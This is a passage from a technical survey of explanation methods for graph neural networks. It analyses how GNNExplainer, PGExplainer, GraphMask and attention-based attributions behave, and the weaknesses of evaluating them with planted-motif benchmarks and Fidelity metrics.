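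They argue that the entropy penalty "merely accelerates" gradient descent. Since mask values start at one half on average, the entropy penalty has no average effect on the first step. The prediction loss and the size penalty determine whether that step raises or lowers an edge's mask value, and the entropy penalty then pushes the value further in the same direction. If the other two terms would have pushed that way at every mask value, the edge's value ends up where it would have without the entropy penalty.

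This describes the average edge, but individual mask values start at random above or below one half. The entropy gradient grows without limit near 0 and 1, while the prediction gradient in the example cannot exceed 2. The entropy penalty therefore dominates close enough to 0 or 1, which makes all 16 binary masks on the four edges local minima, including the empty mask and the one that keeps only D.

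Some of these minima are hard to reach. With $\beta = 1$ and only D kept, A's mask value would have to be below about 0.003 to stay near 0. B's final value depends much more on its starting value. Once A has reached 1 and C and D have reached 0, B rises to 1 if its mask value is above about 0.46 and otherwise falls to 0. Without the entropy penalty, B would rise to 1 from any starting point.

Redundant edges make the starting values matter even more. Suppose a model's score is 2 if either or both of two neighbours send their messages. If each message counts in proportion to its mask value, every pair of mask values that adds up to 1 gives the same prediction and the same size penalty. The entropy penalty is lowest at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one neighbour ends up looking essential and the other irrelevant, and the random starting values determine which.

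The balance between the penalties also changes with the size of the graph, because the formula divides the entropy penalty, but not the size penalty, by the number of edges. At the default weights, a mask value of 0.9 in a graph with 100 edges gets an upward push of 0.022 from the entropy penalty and a downward push of 0.005 from the size penalty. With 1,000 edges, the upward push is only 0.0022, so the size penalty is stronger.

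### Following the sign of the gradient

He and Mishne prove that in a network with one linear layer and two classes, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. The size of a contribution doesn't matter, so an edge that adds 0.01 is included just like one that adds 2.

A second result covers deeper networks, but it considers one edge at a time and holds the others fixed. If the score always increases as the edge's mask value rises from 0 to 1, the best value is 1, and if the score always decreases, the best value is 0. This condition is strong because the gradient in a nonlinear network can change sign between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer also adjusts all the edges together, which the proof does not cover.

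He and Mishne tested how far this explains GNNExplainer's behaviour by comparing its masks with those from a rule they call Positive Gradients. The rule gives an edge a 1 if the gradient of the score with respect to its mask value is positive and a 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional and 0 when they have no edges in common.

Their first test used a task that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer designed in 2021. A graph has 2,000 nodes (10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey), and a one-layer linear GNN predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. With a size weight of 0.001 and no entropy penalty, the average similarity was 0.998. This is strong evidence for the theory in this setting, where it should hold best.

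On a version of the Infection benchmark with a four-layer GNN and the default penalties, the similarity was 0.847. This number is harder to interpret because even a mask of all ones would reach 0.85 if 72% of the edges had positive gradients. It should be compared with simple baselines, and He and Mishne include both an all-ones mask and a random one. Training may also have stopped early. They used 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, compared with 0.5 in the first test. With Adam, a common optimiser that moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, a mask value starting at 0.5 would only reach about 0.57.

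He and Mishne also checked how often the gradient changes sign as mask values go from 1 to 0, using three GNN architectures with one to five layers. The gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges on five node-classification datasets, but for almost all edges on three graph-classification datasets. GNNExplainer still resembled Positive Gradients on the graph-classification datasets, and they suggest that the penalties push the mask towards the answer that the gradients give when mask values are 1. That may be right, but their proof doesn't cover this case. The graph classifiers also used layer normalisation, which rescales node vectors and could be one cause of the sign changes.

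### Recovering negative evidence

Since GNNExplainer removes whatever lowers the target class's score, running it again for the opposite class should recover the negative evidence. In the four-neighbour example, the second run would keep D and remove A and B. He and Mishne tried this on the red and blue nodes and subtracted the second mask from the first. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

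The similarity is high partly because of the task. A model that compares two counts can give every red neighbour the same positive contribution and every blue neighbour the same negative one, so the signs contain nearly all the information. For A, B, C and D, the subtraction gives +1, +1, 0 and −1. The signs are right, but A and B look equally important, and the similarity with the true contributions is only 0.88.

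With more than two classes, there is no single opposite class. When He and Mishne added green nodes as a third class, even the raw gradients stopped marking the other colours as negative. The model could learn positive evidence for each class separately. A blue neighbour then lowers the probability of "red" by raising the score of "blue", and the gradient of the "red" score doesn't show this.

Another remedy is to look for explanations that are necessary as well as sufficient. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, classify GNNExplainer as a method that looks only for sufficient explanations. Their method, NSEG, rewards a mask when the model gives the predicted class a high probability on the explanation and a low probability on the rest of the graph. NSEG keeps both the size and entropy penalties.

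Ignoring the random noise that NSEG adds, its reward for edges alone is the first probability minus the second. Keeping A and B gives 0.92 − 0.27 = 0.65, while keeping only A gives 0.88 − 0.38 = 0.50. B is now worth keeping even at a size weight of 0.1, where GNNExplainer dropped it. D is still dropped, because leaving it out of the explanation raises the first probability and having it in the rest of the graph lowers the second.

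Gradients can provide the signs directly if each copy of an edge in the computation tree has its own mask value. He and Mishne prove that in a linear network, the gradient for one copy equals the change in the score from deleting that copy, and that the gradients within a layer add up to the score. With one mask value per edge, these equalities can fail even in a linear network, because a path that crosses the same edge twice squares that edge's mask value. They extend the result to networks with ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to 0, but only on average and only by assuming that all units switch on independently with the same probability.

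### PGExplainer: one network for all masks

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network to produce the masks for all predictions. Their method, PGExplainer, takes the trained GNN's vectors for an edge's two nodes and outputs a real number $\omega_{ij}$, whose sigmoid is the probability of keeping the edge. For node classification, the network also takes the target node's vector as input, so the same edge can have different scores for different targets.

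During training, PGExplainer draws random soft masks from these probabilities:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Low temperatures give nearly binary masks, but Luo and colleagues found that fairly high ones, falling from 5 to 2, worked well. The GNN therefore receives mostly partial messages while the explainer is being trained. After training, explaining a new prediction takes a single pass through the small network, which Luo and colleagues measured as up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

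Unlike GNNExplainer's loss, which compares the masked prediction with the predicted class alone, this loss compares it with the original probabilities, so exceeding the original 0.82 counts as an error. Applied directly to the four mask values with a size weight of 0.05, this loss would set A to 0.67 and the others to 0. GNNExplainer's loss set A to 1 and B to 0.39 at the same weight. D is missing in both cases because reducing A's message avoids overconfidence with a smaller penalty than keeping D's.

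Luo and colleagues used a size weight of 0.05 and an entropy weight of 1, then varied both. PGExplainer remained competitive without either penalty on all their synthetic datasets except BA-Community, which has two linked communities and eight classes. The entropy penalty mattered there. PGExplainer probably did well without the penalties on the other datasets because the shared network already restricts the masks, since it must give similar scores to edges with similar node vectors. However, the study measured AUROC against planted patterns. AUROC depends only on the ranking of edges, so the penalties could change how many edges pass a threshold without changing the AUROC.

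The paper also describes the size penalty as applying to $\omega_{ij}$ itself, which would pull $\omega_{ij}$ towards 0 and the probability towards one half. To make the explanation sparse, as Luo and colleagues intend, the penalty has to apply to the probability or the mask value.

The PGExplainer paper proposes two further penalties, which it leaves out of its main comparison. A budget penalty is zero until the mask values add up to more than a chosen limit, so it doesn't push small explanations to become smaller. A connectivity penalty encourages edges that share a node to have similar mask values. In a test on a noisy graph, PGExplainer found separate pieces without this penalty and a connected explanation with it. Connected explanations are easier to read, but a model can rely on separate parts of a graph, so this penalty could make an explanation more plausible and less faithful.

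Later mask methods have kept the original size and entropy penalties. Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) use both in *RAW-Explainer* to explain predicted links in knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled edges between entities. They also note that the model that evaluates the masks has to stay frozen, because a model trained together with the explainer could learn to rely on edges with low mask values, and the mask would no longer show which edges matter.

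Another problem is that a heavily masked graph may look unlike anything in the frozen model's training data. Kubo and colleagues therefore evaluate masks with a second GNN, trained on graphs with randomly deleted edges, which should make predictions on small subgraphs more reliable. But the mask then reflects the edges the second GNN uses, and the original model may use different ones.

### GraphMask and hindsight bias

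Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, deal with the problem of unfamiliar graphs differently. Their method, GraphMask, replaces a message instead of shrinking it:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1-z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

The gate $z$ is 1 if the message from $u$ to $v$ in layer $k$ stays and 0 if the learned baseline $b^{(k)}$ replaces it. A GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of the messages to those nodes are removed, even if their content didn't matter. Replacing messages instead of removing them keeps their number the same. Each layer has its own gates, so an edge can matter in one layer and not in another.

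GraphMask also replaces the fixed weight on the size penalty with a limit on how far the masked output may differ from the original. It minimises the expected number of open gates within that limit, adjusting the relative weight of the two aims during training. Every gate above 0 counts as fully open, because even a small fraction of a message can carry information.

The tolerance affects the explanation too. Suppose the method treats the four neighbours separately, replaces messages with 0 and measures the difference by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. With a tolerance of 0.03, the value that Schlichtkrull and colleagues used, A alone is enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the smallest acceptable set is A, B and D. The set needs D because without it the probability would be too high.

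A small network computes each gate from the message and the vectors of the message's sender and receiver nodes. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train this network on many examples and then apply it to new ones, which they call amortisation. This is meant to prevent hindsight bias, where a method that is given the prediction finds a small subgraph that reproduces it, even though the model used much more of the graph.

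They demonstrate the bias on star graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each connect to a central node by a coloured edge. Given two colours, a one-layer GNN predicts with perfect accuracy whether there are more edges of the first colour than of the second. This requires both counts, so the correct explanation contains every edge of those two colours and no others.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
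|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8% | 100% |

Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the correct explanation, and recall is the share of the correct explanation that the method selects. Every edge GNNExplainer selected was correct, but it missed five out of six correct edges. If a graph has four red edges and two blue ones, keeping a single red edge is enough to get the answer "more red". If red doesn't outnumber blue, an empty graph gives the right answer. Amortised GraphMask avoids these shortcuts because each gate is computed only from its own edge, so it can't depend on whether there is another red edge.

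Whether GNNExplainer fails this test depends on the question being asked. One red edge is sufficient in the weak sense, where the model receives only the explanation. It isn't sufficient in the strict sense, because adding back the two blue edges changes the answer, and it doesn't show that the model compares two counts. GraphMask also has a drawback, because its local gates can't detect when an edge is redundant in a particular graph. They are therefore better at showing which kinds of edge a model uses in general than at finding which edges were decisive in one case.

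A similar pattern appeared in a three-layer GNN that answers questions from several documents. GNNExplainer gave 83.8% of its total score to edges in the top layer and 4.3% to those in the bottom layer. Yet removing all the bottom layer's edges reduced accuracy from 59.0% to 33.1%, while removing the top layer's reduced it to 52.0%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a few top-layer edges pointing at the predicted answer were usually enough to reproduce the prediction. Amortised GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Removing all of a layer's edges may disrupt a model for other reasons, but the bottom layer's much larger effect is hard to reconcile with GNNExplainer's scores.

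When fitted separately to each example, GraphMask put 91.0% of its retained edges in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom layer. The amortised version has the same gates and learned baselines, so the difference between their results comes from the separate fitting.

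## Tests on synthetic graphs with a planted explanation

Schlichtkrull and colleagues could count the edges that GNNExplainer missed in their star graphs because they had written the labelling rule themselves. Synthetic data is appealing because the correct explanation is known. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* that finding the correct explanation for images and text takes expensive human judgement, whereas a program can compute it for some graph tasks. The best-known comparisons of attention weights with learned masks therefore use random graphs with a small pattern, or motif, planted in them.

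### Houses, rings and grids

Ying and colleagues built four node-classification datasets that many later papers have reused. The most popular, BA-Shapes, starts from a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph grown so that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many neighbours. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses" to random nodes of this graph, then added some random edges as noise. Each house is a square with a triangular roof, with five nodes and six edges in total. The GNN must classify each of the 700 nodes as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not in a house. For a node in a house, the planted explanation is the whole house.

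BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes random features that differ between the two halves, so there are eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids instead. In both, the two classes are motif nodes and tree nodes. Luo and colleagues added a graph-classification dataset, BA-2motifs, in which half the graphs contain a house and half contain a five-node ring.

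Ying and colleagues graded an explainer by how well its scores separate the edges of the planted motif from all other edges. Luo and colleagues reported this as an AUROC, and most of the results below are also AUROCs.

### The early results against attention

GNNExplainer beat its two baselines, averaged attention and a gradient method, by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. A year later, Luo and colleagues also used averaged attention as a baseline. Their method, PGExplainer, improved on the best earlier method by up to 13.0% on node classification and 24.7% on graph classification.

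These results are weaker evidence against attention than they look, because both groups trained a separate GAT for the attention baseline and used the masks to explain a different GNN. A low score for attention could come from the attention weights, from averaging them, or from the GAT having learned something different from the other GNN.

The GAT may not have learned anything on some of these datasets. BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid have no node features, so a common choice is to give every node the same constant input vector. All the messages in a GAT layer are then identical. Since attention weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of the messages is that same message whatever the weights are, and every node ends up with the same vector and the same predicted class.

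The training failures in Longa and colleagues' experiments mostly fit this argument. Their GAT fell short of 95% training accuracy on all four of their datasets without node features and reached that threshold on both datasets with them. A GraphSAGE model, which averaged its messages without attention, should have failed on the same four datasets for the same reason. It failed on three but reached 100% on BA-Shapes, so the nodes there may have had some distinguishing input.

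If the GAT in the 2019 comparison had constant inputs, its attention scores were all equal and its weights depended only on how many neighbours each node had. Such weights could still get an AUROC well above 0.5 on BA-Shapes. The top of a house usually has two neighbours, so with the self-loop each message gets a third of the weight. Based on Luo and colleagues' edge counts, a node in the base graph has nine or ten neighbours on average, so each message there gets about a tenth. House edges would therefore rank high without any learning. This difference mostly disappears on Tree-Grid, because inner tree nodes have three neighbours and grid nodes have two to four. GNNExplainer also had its largest lead on Tree-Grid, which is consistent with the GAT having had constant inputs but does not prove it.

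### GAtt and masks on the same model

Shin and colleagues avoided the problem of separate models by applying every method to the same trained networks. They also gave each node in BA-Shapes its number of neighbours as a feature, and their three-layer GAT then labelled 95.7% of the test nodes correctly.

Shin and colleagues' other synthetic dataset was a version of Infection with 5,000 nodes. Each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and all nodes more than three steps away share one class. The planted explanation for a node's label is the shortest path to it from that infected node. Shin and colleagues graded explanations only for the 974 nodes with a single shortest path.

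| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Averaged attention | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Plain gradient | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |
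| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

GAtt and averaged attention use the same weights, but GAtt follows the computation tree instead of averaging. On BA-Shapes with a GAT, this raises the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.959 and moves attention from below GNNExplainer to above it. The 2019 ranking was therefore partly due to how Ying and colleagues combined the weights.

The effect is largest on Infection with GATv2, where averaged attention scores 0.472, slightly below chance, and GAtt scores 0.863 from the same attention weights. This GATv2 labels 99.9% of test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for the GAT, so a reader who looked only at averaged attention would conclude that the more accurate model had ignored the infection path.

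On BA-Shapes, however, a plain gradient does as well as GAtt. FastDnX, which fits a simpler model to the GNN and explains the simpler model, is the best method on BA-Shapes but close to chance on Infection with GATv2. GraphMask is near chance on BA-Shapes, although its amortised version found every correct edge in the star graphs. PGExplainer's 0.500 on BA-Shapes with GATv2 is what a method gets when it gives all edges the same score. This looks more like a failed training run than a weakness of masks. I would not rank the methods in general from two datasets with results this varied.

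GAtt's advantage also shrinks with a different architecture. In case studies with SuperGAT, another attention model, Shin and colleagues found that GAtt picked out the infection path less clearly.

### When the model does not need the planted motif

All these AUROCs are meaningful measures of explanation only if the GNN uses the planted motif, which it may not do. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) made this problem widely known. The pitfalls it describes include redundant evidence, weak models and trivial baselines, the last of which can affect BA-Shapes.

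When a house's bottom corner connects to the base graph, an explainer can reach an AUROC close to 1 for the node at the top of the house without using the GNN. It only has to rank edges by their distance from that node, which puts all six house edges ahead of every edge in the base graph, apart from any noise edges. Shin and colleagues observed that GAtt strongly favours nearby edges even within a house, and they connect this with the warning from Faber and colleagues. A distance ranking would therefore be a more useful baseline here than random scores.

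Redundant evidence is easy to find in Infection. If two infected nodes are both two steps from the target, on different paths, the GNN could rely on either. Shin and colleagues leave such cases out. Longa and colleagues keep them and grade the explainer against whichever valid path gives the highest AUROC. This avoids marking a correct answer wrong, but it also raises the score of a poor explainer, which with five valid paths has five chances to match one by luck.

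A weak model may not have learned the planted rule, so Longa and colleagues discard every GNN with less than 95% training accuracy. This threshold would probably have excluded the GAT on Infection for which GAtt scored 0.998.

A GNN can reach high accuracy without detecting the planted motif, because networks add constants, called bias terms, to their scores. Suppose a GNN trained on BA-2motifs starts with a score of +5 for "house" and subtracts 10 if it detects a ring. It classifies every graph correctly without ever checking for a house. For a graph with a house, the correct explanation is that no ring was present, so no edge should get a high importance score. An explainer that gives all edges the same score would be correct, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

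Longa and colleagues found signs of this behaviour, which they call laziness, in trained models. In their House-Color dataset, every graph has one house of a single colour, blue for one class and green for the other. The classes are symmetric, so the data makes neither easier to learn. Yet each pairing of a GNN with an explainer did well on only one class, probably because the GNN had learned to detect one colour and treat the other class as the default.

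A model can also use the planted motif without the motif being enough to produce its prediction. In the Stars dataset, a GNN classifies random graphs by whether they have one, two, or more than two star-shaped motifs attached. When Longa and colleagues removed the random part and gave their trained models only the planted stars, every model predicted "more than two", even for a single star, although they were about 99% accurate on whole graphs. The total number of nodes was meant to fall in the same range for all classes, so a graph with more stars has a smaller random part. Perhaps the models treated a small random part as a sign of many stars, which would explain why they predicted "more than two" when it was removed.

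Infection is a better test than BA-Shapes in this respect. Information about an infected node can reach a GNN's prediction only through messages from that node, so a model with 99.9% accuracy almost has to use the planted path. A low AUROC therefore counts against the explainer. But the planted answer is incomplete. To predict that the nearest infected node is two steps away, the GNN must also rule out infection in the direct neighbours. It needs the edges from healthy neighbours to do this, but an explainer that highlights those edges is marked wrong.

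### Part of a house can be enough

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a GNN needs the whole house to classify a node. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN without attention, on BA-Shapes and then gave it only selected pieces of the graph around a target node. For nodes on the left side of the middle row, the GCN predicted the correct class in nearly all cases, whether it was given the whole house, only the triangle or only the square. The entropy was about the same for all three.

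They also compared average entropies for the three positions in the house:

| Input to the GCN | Top nodes | Middle nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Full neighbourhood | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the model is barely more certain when given the house than when given the target node alone. For middle nodes, the full neighbourhood does slightly better than the house. The house is clearly the best of the three inputs only for bottom nodes.

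This matters for masks in particular, because a size penalty is meant to remove edges that the prediction doesn't need. If a mask keeps the three edges of the triangle and sets everything else to 0, the triangle edges rank above all the edges outside the house, but the other three house edges tie with those outside edges, so the AUROC is 0.75. A mask that keeps the whole house gets 1, even if the GNN needs only the triangle, so an explainer can score lower for removing unnecessary edges.

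Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest choosing the reference answer separately for each model and class by searching for the motif that gives the lowest entropy. This would at least tie the answer to the model. However, GNNExplainer optimises something close to low entropy on an isolated subgraph, so the new reference would favour explainers of that type. It would also tend to omit edges that are necessary but redundant for the model's confidence, as well as all negative evidence.

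The same difficulty appears in Longa and colleagues' Grid dataset, where half the graphs contain a three-by-three grid. The random part contains no squares, so a model can recognise the class from a single square, but the planted explanation is the whole grid.

For real molecules, researchers disagree about which parts form the correct explanation. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used a set of 4,337 molecules that they call MUTAG, which is much larger than the 188-compound set of the same name. Ying and colleagues considered GNNExplainer successful because it highlighted a carbon ring together with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues pointed out that carbon rings occur in both classes, so they treated only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as correct and counted the ring against GNNExplainer. Neither definition of a correct explanation depends on what the trained GNN computes.

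### The wrong edges at the top of a good ranking

An explainer can also have a high AUROC when most of its top-ranked edges are wrong. Suppose a target's neighbourhood contains six house edges and 300 others, and an explainer ranks six wrong edges first, followed by the six house edges. Each house edge ranks above 294 of the 300 others, so the AUROC is 0.98, but a user who looks at the top six edges sees no part of the house.

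Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how much this matters for GNNExplainer. Besides the AUROC, they computed the area under the precision–recall curve, which drops quickly when wrong edges rank near the top. They also computed recall, the share of planted edges that remain after they cut the explanation to a fixed size.

| Target nodes | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve | Recall with 6 edges | Recall with 20 edges |
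|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, top | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| House, middle | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| House, bottom | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring in Tree-Cycles | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

For middle nodes, where the AUROC is 0.98, the six highest-scoring edges include about three of the six house edges. The top 20 edges include most of the house, but at least 14 of them are outside it.

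The usual cut-off of six edges relies on knowing the answer, since the planted house has six edges. On a real graph, nobody knows how large the correct explanation is. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend choosing the size by a search on separate test data.

They also checked whether the GNN still gives its original answer when it receives only the final subgraph. GNNExplainer's six-edge subgraphs changed the predicted class for 66% of top nodes. Over BA-Shapes as a whole, the figure was 19% for GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer. GNNExplainer's best results in the table above are for top nodes, so agreement with the planted house did not guarantee even weak sufficiency.

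### ShapeGGen and a comparison of twelve explainers

Agarwal and colleagues responded to these pitfalls with ShapeGGen, which generates graphs with planted explanations, and GraphXAI, a software library for running the comparisons. ShapeGGen starts with many copies of a motif, grows a small random graph around each and connects the pieces. A node's label depends on how many motifs lie within one step of it. In the standard version, the motif is a house shape, and nodes belong to one of two classes depending on whether they have one house nearby or two. Users can vary the motif, the number of informative features and how similar neighbouring nodes are.

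Agarwal and colleagues score explanations with the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements in both the explanation and the planted answer divided by the number in either. If an explainer picks five nodes and three of them belong to a five-node house, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. When several answers are valid, they use the score for the best match. Unlike the AUROC, the index does not rise when an explainer ranks hundreds of distant edges below the motif.

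The score also depends on the size of the planted explanation, because the explanation being scored always consists of the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. In a neighbourhood of 80 nodes with 10 planted ones, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.5, because just 10 of the 20 selected nodes are planted.

The planted answer may also be too large. Agarwal and colleagues define it to include motifs anywhere in the GNN's receptive field, which is three steps in their standard dataset, but the label depends only on motifs within one step. The construction also doesn't force a GNN to use all five nodes of a house to count it. ShapeGGen makes the data easier to control, but researchers still have to check which part of the motif each trained model uses.

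Among eight explainers, SubgraphX did best on average on the ShapeGGen node-classification datasets, with explanations 146% more accurate than those of the other methods. It searches connected subgraphs and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. No method was best on every measure. Explanations were much less faithful when the planted motif was a house than when it was a triangle.

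Longa and colleagues varied the models more, testing twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures and six datasets. They controlled for some shortcuts, for example by matching the average size of graphs with and without a grid. SubgraphX had the best average AUROC on graph classification and GNNExplainer on node classification, where PGExplainer did very poorly. In graph classification, GCN was the easiest architecture to explain and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) the hardest, although both are simple. Longa and colleagues suggest this may be because developers have mostly tested their explainers on GCNs. If so, an explainer's AUROC on a GCN is a poor guide to how well it will do on other architectures.

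Neither comparison includes attention weights as an explainer. Agarwal and colleagues used GIN and GCN models, which have no attention weights, and Longa and colleagues explained their GATs only with other methods. The evidence for GAtt on planted explanations therefore still comes only from the two datasets of Shin and colleagues.

Longa and colleagues also compared the AUROC with a measure of sufficiency, and the two seemed to conflict on BA-Shapes. Several explainers had an AUROC close to 1 but sufficiency scores no higher than 0.6 to 0.7. Longa and colleagues suggest that these explanations lacked a few edges the GNN needed.

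Their scale makes this hard to conclude. They take $F$, the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the GNN receives only the explanation, and convert it to

$$\frac{n}{2n-1}\,(1-F)$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. BA-Shapes has four classes, so an explanation that preserves the probability exactly, with $F = 0$, gets 0.57. If the GNN is already 98% certain on the full graph, no explanation can get more than 0.58. A score of 0.6 may look like a failure, but on this scale it means that the highlighted part alone gave the class at least as high a probability as the whole graph did.

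## Tests that remove or weaken edges in trained models

A tester can check an explanation by changing the edges it marks and seeing what the model then predicts. This is more direct than comparing the explanation with a planted one, and it works on any dataset. But the result depends on how many edges the tester changes and what replaces them, and the changed graph may be unlike any the model was trained on.

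### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Fidelity+ measures how much the prediction changes when the tester removes the explanation from the graph. Fidelity− measures how much it changes when the model receives only the explanation. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, count how often the predicted class changes. For $N$ predictions, where $S_i$ is the explanation of the $i$-th prediction and $\hat y_i(\cdot)$ is the class that the model predicts from a given graph:

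$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i(G_i\setminus S_i)=\hat y_i(G_i)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i(S_i)=\hat y_i(G_i)\big]$$

A necessary explanation has a Fidelity+ close to 1, and a sufficient one has a Fidelity− close to 0, so higher values are better only for Fidelity+. A second version of both measures averages the drop in the predicted class's probability instead of counting how often that class changes.

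The node with neighbours A, B, C and D, which contribute +2, +0.5, 0 and −1, shows how the second version behaves. The model gives the class a probability of 0.82 on the full graph. (The differences below come from unrounded probabilities.)

| Explanation | Probability without it | Fidelity+ | Probability with it alone | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
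| A and B | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.92 | −0.11 |
| A and D | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0 |

A and D make the two largest contributions, but they do much worse as an explanation than A and B because D's message is evidence against the class. An explainer that reports negative evidence therefore scores lower on both measures.

The ranking of subgraphs can also depend on whether the test counts the sign of the change. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) use the absolute difference in *GInX-Eval*, so a subgraph that makes the model more confident also counts as an error. By this measure, A and D, with a difference of 0.09, preserve the prediction better than A and B, with 0.11. The signed difference reverses this ranking. It also favours mask methods such as GNNExplainer, whose loss rewards any rise in the class's probability. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) criticise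 this feature of the loss in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*.

### Equal sizes, soft masks and cut-offs

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that an explainer that marks every edge gets a perfect result if the tester counts only changed classes. Keeping all four edges reproduces the prediction, so Fidelity− is 0 and the explanation looks sufficient. Removing them leaves a score of 0, which is too low for the class, so Fidelity+ is 1 and the explanation also looks necessary.

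Fidelity+ removes the whole explanation at once, so adding irrelevant edges to an explanation does not lower its score. Comparisons between explainers are therefore fair only when their explanations are the same size. GraphFramEx argues that explanations that are too big are not necessary, because they contain irrelevant edges. This is true under a stricter definition of necessity than the one Fidelity+ tests, where every change inside the explanation has to matter.

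Three common ways of cutting down a mask produce explanations of different sizes. A sparsity level keeps a fixed percentage of edges, so explanations grow with the graph. A threshold keeps every edge whose mask value is above, say, 0.5, so the size depends on how high a method's values tend to be. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of edges, and GraphFramEx uses it with $k = 10$ for its main results.

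The choice between a threshold and a fixed number of edges can change the Fidelity+ of a single mask. With a size weight of 0.05 and no entropy penalty, GNNExplainer's loss gave edges A, B, C and D mask values of 1, 0.39, 0 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only A, for a Fidelity+ of 0.44. Keeping the top two edges, A and B, gives 0.55. If three edges are kept, C and D tie for third place, so the score depends on how the tie is broken. Adding C leaves Fidelity+ at 0.55, while adding D lowers it to 0.32.

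When a method gives most edges a value of zero, a test can continue past the method's last non-zero edge. Amara and colleagues point out in GInX-Eval that the test is then scoring random choices, so they compare methods on the top 10% to 30% of edges, depending on the dataset.

A tester can also leave the mask soft, so that B's message arrives at 39% strength. The kept explanation then gives a probability of 0.90. If removal multiplies each message by one minus its mask value, Fidelity+ is 0.48, between the values for A alone and for A with B. A soft test uses more of the information in the mask, but a reader who sees only the highlighted edges sees a different explanation from the one tested.

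### Twelve explainers on real graphs

GraphFramEx compares twelve explanation methods on ten public datasets, including citation networks, Wikipedia pages and Facebook pages. Amara and colleagues explained predictions for 100 test nodes per dataset, mostly made by GCNs, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Their characterization score is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+, which measures necessity, and one minus Fidelity−, which measures sufficiency. If Fidelity+ is 0.2 and Fidelity− is 0.1, the score is only 0.33, so high sufficiency cannot make up for low necessity.

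Most of the methods found sufficient explanations, with Fidelity− close to 0, but few found necessary ones. Only Saliency, Occlusion and Distance had a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting. Saliency, which is a plain gradient, had the best overall characterization score and was the fastest. Occlusion deletes one edge at a time and records the effect. It did better than Saliency at finding sufficient explanations and had the best score for explaining the model with hard masks, but it was about 10,000 times slower.

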